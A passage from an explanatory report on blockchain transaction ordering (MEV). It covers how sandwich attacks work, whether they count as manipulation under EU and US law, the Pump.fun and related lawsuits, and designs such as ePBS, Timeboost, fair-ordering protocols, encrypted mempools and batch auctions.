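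The ban on manipulation fits the public case better. It covers trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secure a price at an abnormal or artificial level, unless the trader had legitimate reasons. It also covers trades that affect a price through deception or contrivance. A regulator could argue that the bot's opening purchase sets an artificial price for one buyer. The operator could reply that a price lasting a fraction of a block has not been "secured", and that every purchase from a pool raises the price.

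Firms that professionally arrange or execute crypto trades must also report suspected abuse, including suspicious aspects of the ledger's operation, "such as the consensus mechanism". ESMA interprets the proposed technical standards to mean that regulated firms may have to detect and report instances of MEV. Firms that took this literally would report to authorities each of the hundreds or thousands of sandwich attacks that happen every day, most of them by operators who cannot be identified.

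British regulators have been more tentative. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2024 that opinions differ on whether MEV raises manipulation concerns, and that the answer may depend on the type of MEV and its context.

### American manipulation law

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives and can also act against fraud and manipulation in ordinary sales of commodities. Courts have held that commodities include cryptocurrencies.

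The CFTC's Rule 180.1 closely follows the SEC's older Rule 10b-5. Both forbid three things:

- using a manipulative device, or a scheme or artifice to defraud
- making an untrue or misleading statement about a material fact
- engaging in a practice that operates as a fraud or deceit on somebody.

An agency needs to prove only one of these, and under Rule 180.1 recklessness is enough. Wire fraud requires both intent to defraud and a material falsehood.

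The jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud because he had used a manipulative device, not because he had made a false statement, according to goodcrypto's *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory*. In the opinion that acquitted him of wire fraud, Judge Subramanian accepted that the evidence supported the jury's finding of manipulation.

In 2015 a federal judge in Chicago held that CFTC Rule 180.1 covers only fraudulent manipulation. The CFTC had accused the food company Kraft of buying $90 million of wheat futures without wanting the wheat, in order to push down the price it paid in the cash market. The judge ruled that real purchases could be fraudulent if they sent the market a false signal of demand, and he let the case proceed. To charge a sandwich attacker under the rule, a regulator would therefore have to say who received a false signal.

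### Is a sandwich attack manipulation?

*Blockchain Transaction Ordering as Market Manipulation* (2023), by Mikołaj Barczentewicz, Alex Sarch and Natasha Vasan, argues that transaction ordering can be market manipulation. In their view, deciding whether a price is artificial involves a partly moral judgement about which market forces are legitimate. One of the three, who also wrote the goodcrypto article, thinks the Eisenberg ruling leaves this theory open and gives stronger support to charges of oracle manipulation.

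In the worked example of a sandwich attack, the bot buys 24.39 ETH just before the victim's purchase, which raises the pool's price from 2,000 to about 2,101 USDC, and sells it all just afterwards. A regulator could point out that the bot bought the ether only because the victim's purchase was pending.

An operator who programs a bot to buy in the pool before the victim does can hardly say that the higher price was an accidental by-product of seeking a profit, because he could have profited without raising the price she paid. If the bot had instead bought the same 24.39 ETH elsewhere at 2,000 USDC and sold it to the pool after the victim's trade, it would have made about 3,660 USDC by correcting the price that she had pushed up, and she would have lost nothing. Buying first in her pool raises the profit to about 4,930 USDC and is the only reason she receives 2.24 ETH less.

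A better defence is that the higher price misled nobody. The victim had signed her transaction before the bot bought, so she did not respond to a false signal, and other traders had no time to see the higher price. Kraft's alleged scheme, by contrast, worked only if other people misread its purchases. The best answer to this defence is the Mango Markets case, in which Eisenberg raised a price so that a contract relying on it would lend him money. The judge found manipulation even though the contract reacted mechanically, as a pool does in a sandwich. The comparison is incomplete, though, because Eisenberg's purchases lasted long enough for traders on other exchanges to see the price.

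The defence could also cite *United States v. Connolly* (2022), which Subramanian relied on. Traders at Deutsche Bank had influenced the figures the bank submitted for a benchmark interest rate, to benefit their own positions. An appeals court overturned their convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the figures were false, even if the conduct offended ordinary ideas of fairness. The ruling helps a sandwich attacker against a charge that requires a false statement, but less against a charge of distorting a price.

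A manipulation charge against a sandwich attacker is arguable and more likely to succeed than a wire-fraud charge, but a court would have to accept that a person can deceive a market by changing what a formula pays out. A regulator would also have to identify the bot's operator and show that the token was a commodity or a security.

### The SEC's questions and an investor's answer

In February 2025 SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce published 48 questions about cryptocurrency for the agency's new crypto task force. In one, she asked how firms registered with the SEC should assess MEV and distinguish its types, and what the market was doing about front-running and sandwich attacks. In another, she asked whether transaction ordering makes it harder for brokers to meet their duty of best execution, which requires them to seek the best terms reasonably available to a customer. The questions did not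 commit the SEC to a position, and in July 2025 ESMA still thought it unclear whether American rules would address MEV.

Regulators may find it more useful to examine brokers' conduct, because they would not have to find the attacker in a sandwich attack. A broker that sends a customer's order to the public mempool with a loose slippage tolerance has arguably failed that customer, whether or not the attack itself is lawful.

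In *The Key Neutrality of Baselayer Markets*, a reply from Paradigm, Grieve and Seira ask the SEC to leave the problem mainly to engineers. Paradigm has a stake in Flashbots and so an interest in the answer. They argue that MEV is not securities fraud because it lacks the required intent, and is not insider trading because it involves neither a breach of duty nor the misuse of confidential information. They also say that builders do not "reorder" transactions, since the network has no original order to change.

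Their point about order is correct but does not help much, because a victim does not have to claim she was first in any queue to complain that somebody placed trades around hers to worsen her price. The insider-trading argument is weaker for private transactions, which users send in confidence.

Grieve and Seira also defend the auction for block space, arguing that it gives the space to whoever values it most. In their example, a searcher pays $900 to carry out an arbitrage worth $1,000, which also brings prices closer together. This argument is persuasive for arbitrage, but in a sandwich attack the bid comes out of the victim's money, so a high bid shows only how much the attacker expects to take.

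### The Pump.fun lawsuit

The main American civil case over paid transaction ordering concerns Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin, a token traded mostly for amusement or speculation. Kendall Carnahan sued the site's owner, Baton Corporation, and three of its founders in January 2025, and Diego Aguilar filed a separate suit soon afterwards. In June, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan combined the two suits and appointed Michael Okafor lead plaintiff, according to a press release on Mondaq.

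The plaintiffs then added three defendants to the case. These were the Solana Foundation; Solana Labs, which develops software for the Solana blockchain; and Jito Labs, whose software lets Solana traders pay for priority. The plaintiffs also brought claims under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law against organised crime that lets private plaintiffs recover three times their losses. They have to prove a pattern of crimes from a fixed list, which includes wire fraud.

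The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had together enabled insiders, early buyers and bots to manipulate the order of transactions at the expense of retail users. This summary comes from Skadden's *Crypto Developer Jito Labs Wins Dismissal of Class Action* (2025), an announcement by Jito's lawyers.

Trade order matters a great deal on Pump.fun because a formula, called a bonding curve, raises a new token's price with each purchase. In an invented example that ignores fees, the curve starts like a constant-product pool with 30 SOL (Solana's currency) and 1 billion tokens. An insider pays to go first and buys 10 SOL worth of tokens. Retail buyers then spend a total of 40 SOL, and the insider sells.

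| | With the insider first | Without the insider |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that retail buyers receive | 375 million | 571 million |
| Insider's profit | 22 SOL | none |
| What retail buyers get back if they all then sell | 18 SOL | 40 SOL |

Someone has to buy first on such a curve, so an early purchase is not wrongful in itself. The plaintiffs' case depends on Pump.fun having told the public that launches were fair while insiders paid to buy first. According to DL News, Pump.fun replied that the complaint identified no presales or insider allocations, and that vague assurances of fairness were "non-actionable puffery", meaning sales talk too general to be true or false.

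Jito asked for dismissal on 5 September 2025, and the plaintiffs dropped it from the case that month, so no judge ruled on whether Jito had acted unlawfully by selling priority. In December McMahon allowed the plaintiffs to file a new complaint after they obtained internal chat logs. According to Crypto Valley Journal, the plaintiffs say the logs include discussion of "validator and priority inclusion paths", which would be the closest thing to direct evidence about ordering.

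### What survived

On 31 August 2026, McMahon ruled on the new complaint and dismissed every claim against Solana Labs, the Solana Foundation and five of their executives, according to Solana Compass' *Federal Judge Clears Solana Labs and Foundation from Burwick Law's Class-Action Lawsuit*.

She also held that two of the tokens, FRED and GRIFFAIN, were not securities. The Supreme Court's test requires buyers of a security to have invested in a common enterprise, and she found that insiders who buy early and sell before a collapse do "the opposite" of sharing the other buyers' fortunes. If other courts follow this reasoning, the worse the insiders behave, the harder it will be for their victims to use securities law. The SEC could not apply Rule 10b-5 to such tokens either, which would leave manipulation in them mostly to the CFTC.

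Losing on that point may have helped the plaintiffs' RICO claims, because Congress has barred private RICO suits based on securities fraud. Carnahan and Okafor can continue their RICO claims against Baton and its founders Alon Cohen, Dylan Kerler and Noah Tweedale. The alleged crimes include wire fraud, based on Cohen's public statements, and unlicensed money transmission. Protos' *Solana Labs dropped from Burwick Law's Pump Fun lawsuit* also lists illegal gambling. McMahon dismissed Aguilar's RICO claims and all claims for unjust enrichment.

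The plaintiffs cannot recover their trading losses, because they did not show that the alleged crimes directly caused those losses. They can still seek transaction fees and execution losses. In the ordinary sense of these terms, receiving 375 million tokens instead of 571 million is an execution loss, and the later fall in the token's price is a trading loss. The smaller claim, for execution losses, is the one that bears on transaction ordering, because a worse price at the moment of purchase is easier to trace to whoever traded first than a later fall in a memecoin's price, which can have many causes.

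The complaint survived because someone at Pump.fun had made public statements that could be false. Prosecutors had no such statements in the cases against Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers. The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations. McMahon also gave their lawyers until 10 September to explain why she should not dismiss the claims against 25 promoters whom they had never served.

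### Who is responsible for a sandwich attack?

By the end of August, the companies behind Solana's network had all left the case, and only the business with customers remained. That is a common result when a wrong depends on several participants. An attack sent through MEV-Boost on Ethereum divides the work like this:

| Participant | What it does | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Picks the victim and writes the trades around hers | Its own bundle |
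| Builder | Puts the bundle in a block and bids for the slot | The whole block |
| Relay | Passes the bid on and later publishes the block | The whole block |
| Validator | Accepts the highest bid | Only the header and the payment, until it has signed |

The searcher is the obvious person to blame, having chosen the victim and intended the result, but searchers can work anonymously from anywhere and usually keep only a few per cent of the money. Most of it goes to validators, who agree to the block without seeing what is in it, so a law that punishes intentional manipulation will be hard to apply to them. A regulator could call it reckless to accept blocks that often contain sandwich attacks, but then people who stake 32 ether at home and run the standard software would be offenders too.

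Builders know more than validators, because they can easily recognise a sandwich, a bundle that places a stranger's purchase between two trades by the same bot. They are also much easier to find than searchers, since a couple of companies build most of Ethereum's blocks. Builders might describe themselves as neutral infrastructure, a defence with which American courts have some sympathy. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a lawsuit against the developers of Uniswap over fraudulent tokens that strangers had sold there, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the securities claims in 2025. However, Uniswap's developers had not selected those tokens or arranged the sales, whereas a builder decides the order of each block and earns more by accepting sandwiches.

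A rule against sandwiching that covered only some builders would do little to stop it. Suppose two builders each have a block worth 0.10 ether, and the one not covered by the rule adds a sandwich worth another 0.02. That builder can now bid up to 0.12, the validator's software takes the higher bid, and the builder who obeyed the rule loses the slot. Sandwiching would move to whoever was willing to do it, unless the rule also covered foreign builders or unless validators and relays refused those builders' blocks.

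Relays can refuse blocks, and several rejected those containing Tornado Cash transactions after the US imposed sanctions on it. But recognising every sandwich is harder than checking transactions against a list of forbidden addresses, especially if the bot spreads its trades over several blocks. Refusing blocks that contain sandwiches would also give a few companies more power to decide which transactions reach the ledger, and ESMA already counts censorship among the risks of concentration.

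In 2023, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together national regulators, recommended that regulators look for a "Responsible Person", meaning anyone with control or sufficient influence over a DeFi product or service, whatever their job title. It also recommended assessing whether that person could identify, disclose and reduce the effects of MEV. This approach works well for a company that runs a trading app, but it is less clear that any one builder or validator has enough influence over a service that thousands of others also help to provide.

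A plaintiff must also name a defendant that legally exists. In late September 2026 Judge Jennifer Rochon, who sits on the same court as McMahon, dismissed a lawsuit over the memecoin LIBRA, which Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had promoted. One defendant was Meteora, the Solana trading protocol used for the launch. According to Infobae's *La justicia de Estados Unidos desestimó la demanda colectiva por $LIBRA* (2026), the plaintiffs had neither explained how the people behind Meteora were associated nor named a president or treasurer, as New York law required. Rochon did not decide whether there had been a fraud.

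Businesses that deal directly with users, such as wallets, trading apps and brokers, are the most practical place for regulators to start. They are identifiable and have customers, they choose where to send orders, and they often set the default slippage tolerance. Regulators could require them to disclose who sees an order and who pays for it, and to use a protected route where one exists. This would leave searchers with fewer orders to attack, although it would not punish them.

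## Attempts to write better ordering rules

A change to the ordering rules affects every bot on the network, including those whose operators a court cannot act against because it cannot identify them. Engineers have been trying such changes since 2020, and bots have adapted to most of those in use.

### Moving the bids off the public network

In the public bidding wars before Flashbots, losing transactions often failed but still took up block space. Mancino and Sevim also report that some bots filled blocks to delay their rivals.

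In early 2021 Flashbots began distributing software that let searchers send sealed bundles straight to miners. Miners who used it picked the most profitable bundles and discarded the rest, which took up no space on the blockchain and cost their senders nothing. The two bots that competed for the mistaken Free Coin order in 2018 could have sent one sealed bid each instead of 85 public ones, and only the winner's trade would have appeared in the block.

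This design directly reduced failed transactions among trades that went through the auction. Its effect on fees is harder to measure. Fees fell sharply in the first half of 2021, but miners raised each block's capacity by a fifth in April, and a crash in cryptocurrency prices reduced demand in May. Ethereum then replaced its fee system in August.

Flashbots replaced a wasteful fight over transaction order with an efficient auction, but the auction did not protect the victims of sandwich attacks, and bundles made the attacks safer for bots. Ben Weintraub, Christof Ferreira Torres and colleagues found in 2022 that miners with more than 99.9 per cent of Ethereum's computing power had joined Flashbots. Miners controlled the order and got most of the proceeds. The most powerful miners were earning over twice as much as before, while everyone else's share had shrunk.

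### Why a few builders win

Since Ethereum switched to validators, builders have competed to sell them whole blocks. Suppose two builders can each make a block worth 0.10 ether from public transactions, and a trading app sends one of them private orders worth another 0.03. That builder bids slightly more than 0.10, wins, and keeps almost 0.03. Searchers earn nothing from a bundle in a losing block, so they favour builders that win often, which helps those builders win again. A successful builder can also use its profits to pay apps for exclusive orders.

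Some builders have a second advantage because they trade on centralised exchanges themselves. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that arbitrage between centralised and decentralised exchanges takes up only about 2 per cent of block space but provides roughly 20 per cent of the value of blocks, and that most of the leading arbitrage firms are integrated with a major builder.

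*Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that three builders made nearly 80 per cent of Ethereum's blocks between late 2023 and early 2024. By October 2024, two firms were making almost 90 per cent.

Their paper also gives an example of how the auction favours builders who attack users. A block has room for three transactions. An honest builder takes the three that pay most, with fees of 30, 20 and 15 gwei, or 65 in total. A fourth transaction pays only 5 gwei, but a builder could make 50 by attacking it. The attacking builder includes the victim's transaction, its own attack and the 30-gwei transaction, so its block is worth 85 and it can outbid the honest builder. The attack is profitable only if it brings in more than 30 gwei, because the builder gives up 35 in fees from the two transactions it leaves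 out and gets only 5 from the victim. Small trades are therefore somewhat safer in busy periods, when fees are higher, though the people making them also pay those higher fees.

### Putting the auction into Ethereum's protocol

The planned replacement for MEV-Boost and its relays is enshrined proposer-builder separation (ePBS), in which "proposer" means the validator whose turn it is. D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7732*, the specification, divide each block into a short part from the validator and a separate list of transactions from the builder. With Ethereum's 12-second slots, the exchange works like this:

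1. A builder deposits a stake of at least 1 ether with the protocol. It then signs a bid that names a payment and the fingerprint of one exact list of transactions.
2. The validator chooses a bid, puts it in the short block and publishes that block at the start of the slot.
3. Other validators vote on the short block within three seconds.
4. The builder publishes the transactions within six seconds.
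5. A committee of 512 validators reports, within nine seconds, whether the transactions arrived on time and whether the data attached to them are available.

The protocol takes the payment from the builder's stake, so the validator does not need a relay to guarantee it. The specification covers several ways in which one side can fail to deliver:

| What happens | Do the transactions take effect? | Does the builder pay? |
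|---|---|---|
| Both sides deliver on time | Yes | Yes |
| The validator is on time, but the builder sends nothing or an invalid list | No | Yes |
| The validator is late, and the builder withholds the list | No | No |
| The validator publishes nothing | No | No |

In the second case, the builder pays only if validators with at least 60 per cent of the stake assigned to that slot voted for the short block on time. This threshold protects a builder from paying for a block that hardly anybody received.

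The design would also prevent a repeat of the April 2023 attack in its original form. The builder's signature covers the fingerprint, so a validator cannot alter the bid. No relay could release the transactions in exchange for a malformed header, because the builder publishes them itself and can wait until it has seen other validators vote. However, a group that controls consecutive slots and more than 20 per cent of all stake could still push the builder's transactions out of the chain and make the builder pay.

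*Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem*, which argues for ePBS, concedes that the change cannot completely remove the incentive to use outside relays. One likely reason is that a builder's stake must cover its bid, so a builder that bids 100 ether for an unusually valuable block must have deposited more than 100 ether in advance. The specification also allows payments outside the protocol, which rely on the builder's promise to pay. Sigma Prime's *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam* objects that the stake makes it harder for new builders to enter an already highly centralised market, and notes that other versions of ePBS don't require one.

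In the proposal's discussion thread, also titled *EIP-7732*, one participant asked whether the change would merely move MEV-Boost's market structure into the protocol. The reply was that the problem to fix was the relay, a "forced trusted player". ePBS addresses that problem, but a builder still decides the order of transactions and can include sandwich attacks.

Wang and colleagues argue that ePBS makes inequality worse. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and 1 if one participant earns everything. In their simulations, the coefficient rose from 0.17 to 0.84, even though validators received 95.4 per cent of the blocks' value. But the lower figure is for a network whose validators build their own blocks, whereas most of Ethereum's validators already outsource the work. The comparison is therefore better evidence against outsourcing block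 building than against moving the existing auction into the protocol.

### The builder's free option

Under ePBS, a builder that wins the auction has to pay whether or not it delivers its block, but it can watch prices on other exchanges for a few seconds before deciding whether to let the block take effect. Mazorra and colleagues compare this to playing roulette in a casino that lets you cancel any losing spin.

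Suppose a builder's block includes its own purchase of $1 million worth of ether, and the price elsewhere is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.1 per cent in the next few seconds. The rest of the block earns the builder $600 in fees. If it always publishes, it either makes $1,600 or loses $400, averaging a gain of $600. If it can cancel the block when the price falls, it makes either $1,600 or nothing, averaging $800. Both averages leave out the bid, which it has to pay anyway. Everyone else with a transaction in a cancelled block has to wait.

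The option also gives builders a reason to take risks that they would otherwise avoid. In the paper's simplest case, the price on the decentralised exchange already matches the price elsewhere, so there is nothing to gain from an ordinary arbitrage. A builder that can cancel still does best by buying about

0.61 × σ × L,

where L is the value of the ether in the pool and σ is the typical price movement during the wait, as a fraction of the price. With $100 million of ether and a typical movement of 0.05 per cent, that is about $30,500. The builder's gain comes mainly from the pool's owners.

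Mazorra and colleagues estimated how often cancelling would have been profitable, using Ethereum blocks from January 2024 to early March 2025 and assuming an eight-second wait. The share of blocks averaged 0.82 per cent but reached about 6 per cent on volatile days, when users most need their trades to go through. If the attached data take two seconds to spread, as the paper assumes, the current deadlines would leave a wait of about seven seconds.

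Shortening the wait or fining builders who cancel would reduce the problem, and both did so in the paper's tests. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge the risk and mention variable penalties, but the specification does not include any. Reforms that protect traders could make cancellations more frequent, because a builder that earns less from the rest of its block loses less by cancelling it.

### When ePBS might arrive

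ePBS is part of an upgrade named Glamsterdam, which developers activated on a test network called Sepolia in October 2026. *Glamsterdam*, a page on Ethereum's website, had forecast a launch on the live network in the last quarter of the year. Developers then called off a second test, planned for late October, after the security firm ChainSecurity warned that a different part of the upgrade could break existing contracts. They rescheduled it for 15 December. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* expects the live launch in late January or early February 2027, but The Block reports that developers have not set a date.

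The following upgrade, Hegotá, is supposed to limit builders' power to leave transactions out. Under a proposal called FOCIL, several validators would each list transactions they had seen in the public mempool. Other validators would then vote against a block that omitted those transactions while it still had room. Builders could still choose the order of transactions. Some developers want to drop the plan and work on protecting Ethereum from quantum computers instead, and the matter was still undecided in late November.

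### First come, first served

The single operator of Arbitrum, one of Ethereum's layer-2 networks, originally processed transactions in the order they arrived, a rule most people consider fair. Because the queue is hidden, a bot cannot read a pending trade and buy ahead of it.

Bots can still race to react to public information. When the price of ether moves on a large centralised exchange, the first bot to reach Arbitrum can trade at the old price. If the opportunity is worth $100, the fastest bot gets all of it, even if another arrives only a thousandth of a second later. Each operator therefore has a reason to pay for better connections, even though the extra speed doesn't help other users.

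Bots can also send many copies of the same trade, hoping that one arrives early. If a failed copy costs one cent, a bot should gain on average by sending another whenever the extra copy raises its chance of winning $100 by more than 0.01 percentage points. These copies clog the network, much as losing bids did on Ethereum before Flashbots.

### Arbitrum's express lane

On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which sells a head start. Every minute, bidders compete in a sealed auction for exclusive use of an express lane. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. For the next minute, the operator delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds. The operator still orders transactions by arrival, and the winner cannot see other people's pending trades.

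Timeboost's designers wanted bots to spend money on auction bids, which go to Arbitrum's DAO, instead of on speed and spam. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, examined 494,608 Timeboost auctions, up to 13 April 2026. The DAO had collected 2,442.84 ether, worth about $7.1 million, or roughly $14 per auction. Much of that money would previously have gone to the bots or into their competition for speed, so Timeboost worked in this respect.

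Few firms could use the express lane profitably, however. Two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, and a reseller called Kairos won 99.74 per cent of the auctions for it. The median auction attracted two bids. Nearly all the trading in the lane was arbitrage with centralised exchanges, where 200 milliseconds can be valuable. Arbitrage between two decentralised exchanges did not earn enough to pay for the lane.

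Timeboost had at best a small effect on spam. Before it started, 13.83 per cent of Arbitrum's transactions failed, compared with 12.61 per cent afterwards, and other changes on the network could explain the difference. In the express lane, 30.49 per cent of transactions failed. Express-lane transactions made up 4.5 per cent of all transactions but about 11 per cent of the failures. A head start does not guarantee that an opportunity will still exist when the transaction runs, and bots kept sending trades on the chance that it would.

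Kairos, which buys the express lane and sells searchers access for individual transactions, made this worse. Messias and Ferreira Torres re-ran six transactions that Kairos had sent in one block, where two had succeeded and four had failed. All six succeeded when each was run alone at the start of the block. Kairos had apparently tested them separately and ignored how each would affect the next. The four that failed had used the express lane without paying Kairos.

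The sale also became less lucrative in 2026. In mid-February, Kairos introduced a service for arbitrage with centralised exchanges, and Selini and Wintermute began using it. From then on, Kairos won about 91 per cent of the auctions. The winner of a second-price auction pays the runner-up's bid, so the auction brings in less money when the runner-up is weak. If two firms value a minute of access at $30 and $25, the winner pays $25, but if both buy through a reseller and the next bidder offers $5, the reseller pays $5. On Arbitrum, the average price fell from $10–$30 to less than $6.

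Messias and Ferreira Torres say that Timeboost allows collusion, but the firms had an innocent reason to switch to paying per transaction, which could easily have been cheaper. The winner of an auction used the lane in only about 11 per cent of the blocks during its minute. Messias and Ferreira Torres recommend shorter rounds, which would waste less of each purchase and might attract more bidders.

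Bidders also struggle to estimate what a minute will be worth. *TimeBoost* (2025) found that bids predicted average profits over longer periods reasonably well, but were a very noisy guide to profits in the minute for sale. This matters for Ethereum, where some developers want builders to buy a slot before deciding what to put in it. The paper concludes that such auctions would probably raise less money and allocate slots less efficiently than the present ones, in which builders bid on finished blocks.

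### Ordering by majority

A first-come, first-served rule depends on trusting one operator to record arrivals honestly. An obvious alternative is to have many nodes record them. If most nodes received transaction A before transaction B, the network would have to process A first.

Unfortunately, no order may satisfy that rule, even if every node is honest. Suppose three transactions reach three nodes in different orders because internet connections vary in speed:

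| Node | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Nodes 1 and 3 received A before B, and nodes 1 and 2 received B before C, so the rule requires the order A, B, C. But nodes 2 and 3 received C before A, so the rule also requires C to come before A. Any order the network chooses contradicts two of the three nodes on at least one pair. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described the same problem in elections.

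Circular orderings can occur even when a rule requires a large majority. Suppose ten nodes each list the same ten transactions, and each node's list starts one place later than the previous node's and wraps around at the end. Nine of the ten nodes then agree on the order of every neighbouring pair, including the last transaction and the first, so the pairwise orderings form a circle. In general, with k nodes and k transactions, k − 1 of the k nodes can agree on each step of a circle, so only a requirement of unanimity rules circles out.

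Mahimna Kelkar, Fan Zhang, Steven Goldfeder and Ari Juels proposed a weaker rule in 2020, along with a family of protocols called Aequitas. If enough nodes received transaction A before transaction B, A must go in the same group as B or an earlier one. The protocols draw an arrow from A to B for each such preference and put transactions whose arrows form a loop into one group. In the three-node example, A, B and C all go into the same group, and the rule does not determine their order within it.

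A new transaction may link one circle to another before the network has finished with the first, so the group keeps growing and its transactions keep waiting. Themis, which Kelkar and others published in 2023, solves this by letting the network release the early part of a group before it knows the rest. It keeps the guarantee about groups and also guarantees that transactions do not wait indefinitely. A leader collects the nodes' lists and works out the order, and the other nodes can check the result. To tolerate f dishonest nodes, Themis needs at least 4f + 1 nodes, so a network of 21 can tolerate five.

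An attacker can create a circle on purpose. Mohammad Amin Vafadar and Majid Khabbazian showed in 2023 that this works even if all the nodes are honest. Suppose every node receives an ordinary trade A before another trade B, and the attacker sends two transactions of his own, X and Y, to different nodes at different times:

| Node | Order of arrival |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, X, Y |
| 2 | Y, A, B, X |
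| 3 | X, Y, A, B |

All three nodes put A before B. But two of them put B before X, two put X before Y, and two put Y before A. The four transactions therefore form a cycle, and the rule no longer guarantees that A will go before B.

Majority ordering still rewards speed. If a bot sees a trade at one node and gets its own transaction to most of the other nodes before the trade arrives, the rule puts the bot first. Messias and Ferreira Torres add that protocols of this kind tend to be complex and slow, and often need several operators where networks such as Arbitrum have one. The designers of Themis found little loss of speed in their own experiments, but those used a fixed set of known nodes, unlike Ethereum, where anyone with enough ether can join.

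### Hiding transactions until the order is fixed

Another approach is to hide what transactions do instead of changing how they are ordered. The simplest version is a commit-reveal scheme. A user first publishes a hash of her instruction, which conceals its contents, and reveals the instruction only after the hash is in a block. ENS uses this method so that bots cannot copy a request for a name and register it first. Its users have to wait at least a minute between the two steps.

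A minute's wait matters little when registering a name, but the price could move while a trader waits. If she can see the new price before revealing her order, she can also abandon an order that has become unprofitable, which gives her the same kind of free option a builder would have under ePBS.

With threshold encryption, she no longer has that choice. She encrypts the transaction with a public key, and each member of a group holds a share of the matching private key, so no single keyholder can read the transaction early. Once the network has fixed the order, the keyholders use their shares to decrypt the transactions.

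For example, the key 7 can be divided among three people so that any two can recover it. A line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 at each step has heights of 10, 13 and 16 at the first, second and third steps, and each person receives one of these numbers as a share. Two people can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can start at any height.

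Requiring more shares for decryption makes spying harder but obstruction easier. If seven of ten keyholders have to cooperate, any seven can read everyone's trades, and probably nobody would find out. But any four can stop decryption by refusing to take part.

Encryption stops bots from designing a sandwich around a particular trade. It doesn't stop arbitrage afterwards, because everyone can see the new prices once the transactions have run. Some information can leak beforehand, such as the sender's address or the size of the transaction. Bots could also predict regular purchases without reading them, as one did on Base.

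Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain based on Ethereum's design, has offered an encrypted mempool called Shutter since 2024. Validators choose whether to take part, so a user has to wait for a participating validator's turn. If a tenth of validators took part, the average wait would be ten slots, or 50 seconds. Researchers have proposed an encrypted mempool called LUCID for Ethereum. The MEV Letter, a weekly digest from Flashbots' forum, lists a suggestion by Murat Akdeniz for decrypting LUCID's transactions within the same slot, with builders putting up collateral that they could lose.

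Private channels are far more common because they need no change to the blockchain. But the user must trust both the company that runs the channel and the builders it uses, and bots have attacked tens of thousands of trades sent this way. Hu and Ruan also warn that private channels may centralise block-building. The builders that receive the most private orders have an advantage in the auction, which gives users a reason to send them even more.

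Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust the companies. In November 2024 Flashbots and two partners launched BuilderNet, which assembles blocks inside processors that are meant to hide data even from the machine's owner. Users then have to trust the processor's manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the processor. The MEV Letter mentions a method for proving that such a machine is in a recognised data centre, where an operator would find it harder to open.

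| Method | Who could read the trade early | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commit-reveal | Only the trader | The trader can back out |
| Threshold encryption | Enough keyholders acting together | Too few keyholders cooperate |
| Private channel | The company and its builders | They delay or drop the trade |
| Secure hardware | Anyone who defeats the processor's protection | The operator switches the machine off |

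### One price for everyone

Batch auctions are meant to remove any advantage from the order in which trades are processed. An exchange collects trades for a short time and settles them all at a single price, instead of processing them one after another. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim recommended this for stock exchanges in 2015. As an example of waste under continuous trading, they cited a cable between New York and Chicago that cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds.

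Suppose a batch contains four orders:

| Trader | Order | Price limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | Buy 10 ETH | At most $2,040 |
| Dan | Buy 5 ETH | At most $2,010 |
| Erin | Sell 8 ETH | At least $1,990 |
| Frank | Sell 7 ETH | At least $2,000 |

The buyers want 15 ETH in total and the sellers offer 15, so everyone can trade at any price from $2,000 to $2,010. If the exchange picks $2,005, it does not matter who sent an order first. A bot that adds a purchase and a sale of 5 ETH pays $10,025 and receives the same amount. Even if its orders change the price, it makes no profit, because both trade at the same price.

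CoW Protocol, which has run on Ethereum since 2021, is the best-known exchange based on this idea. Users sign orders with price limits, and competing firms called solvers propose ways to fill them. The exchange favours the proposal that gives users the most beyond those limits. A smart contract checks the signatures and limits before any money moves.

The solver still chooses the exact price and which orders to include. In the example, raising the price from $2,000 to $2,010 moves $150 from the buyers to the sellers without breaking anyone's limit. A solver could favour a customer, or itself if it is one of the sellers. It may also leave an order out and claim that it found no match. Competition limits this only if another solver could have done better. A firm with unusually good access to prices needs only to beat the second-best proposal and can keep the difference, much as a builder with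 exclusive orders can.

Most batches do not balance as neatly as this one, so the solver buys or sells the remainder elsewhere, often in an ordinary pool. If it sends that transaction through the public mempool, a bot can sandwich it. Solvers therefore use private channels too, and have to trust the companies that run them.

Solvers can also exploit the formula that compares their proposals. A solver might create a worthless token and trade it with itself to make its proposal appear to benefit users greatly. CoW Protocol's rules forbid inventing tokens or orders for this purpose. The contract cannot recognise every trick, so the exchange requires solvers to post a bond, which they can lose if people decide they broke the rules.

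### Removed, sold, hidden or moved

In a sandwich attack, a bot profits from somebody's discretion over the order of transactions. The designs differ in what they do with that discretion:

| Design | What happens to the discretion |
|---|---|
| Flashbots auction, MEV-Boost | Sold to searchers and builders |
| ePBS | Still sold, though builders can also cancel their blocks |
| First come, first served | Removed if the operator is honest, but speed becomes valuable |
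| Timeboost | The operator sells a head start every minute |
| Aequitas and Themis | Moved from one operator to many nodes, except within circles |
| Threshold encryption | Hidden from whoever sets the order, while keyholders could look |
| Private channels | Moved to the company and the builders it uses |
| Batch auction | Removed within the batch, while the solver chooses the price |

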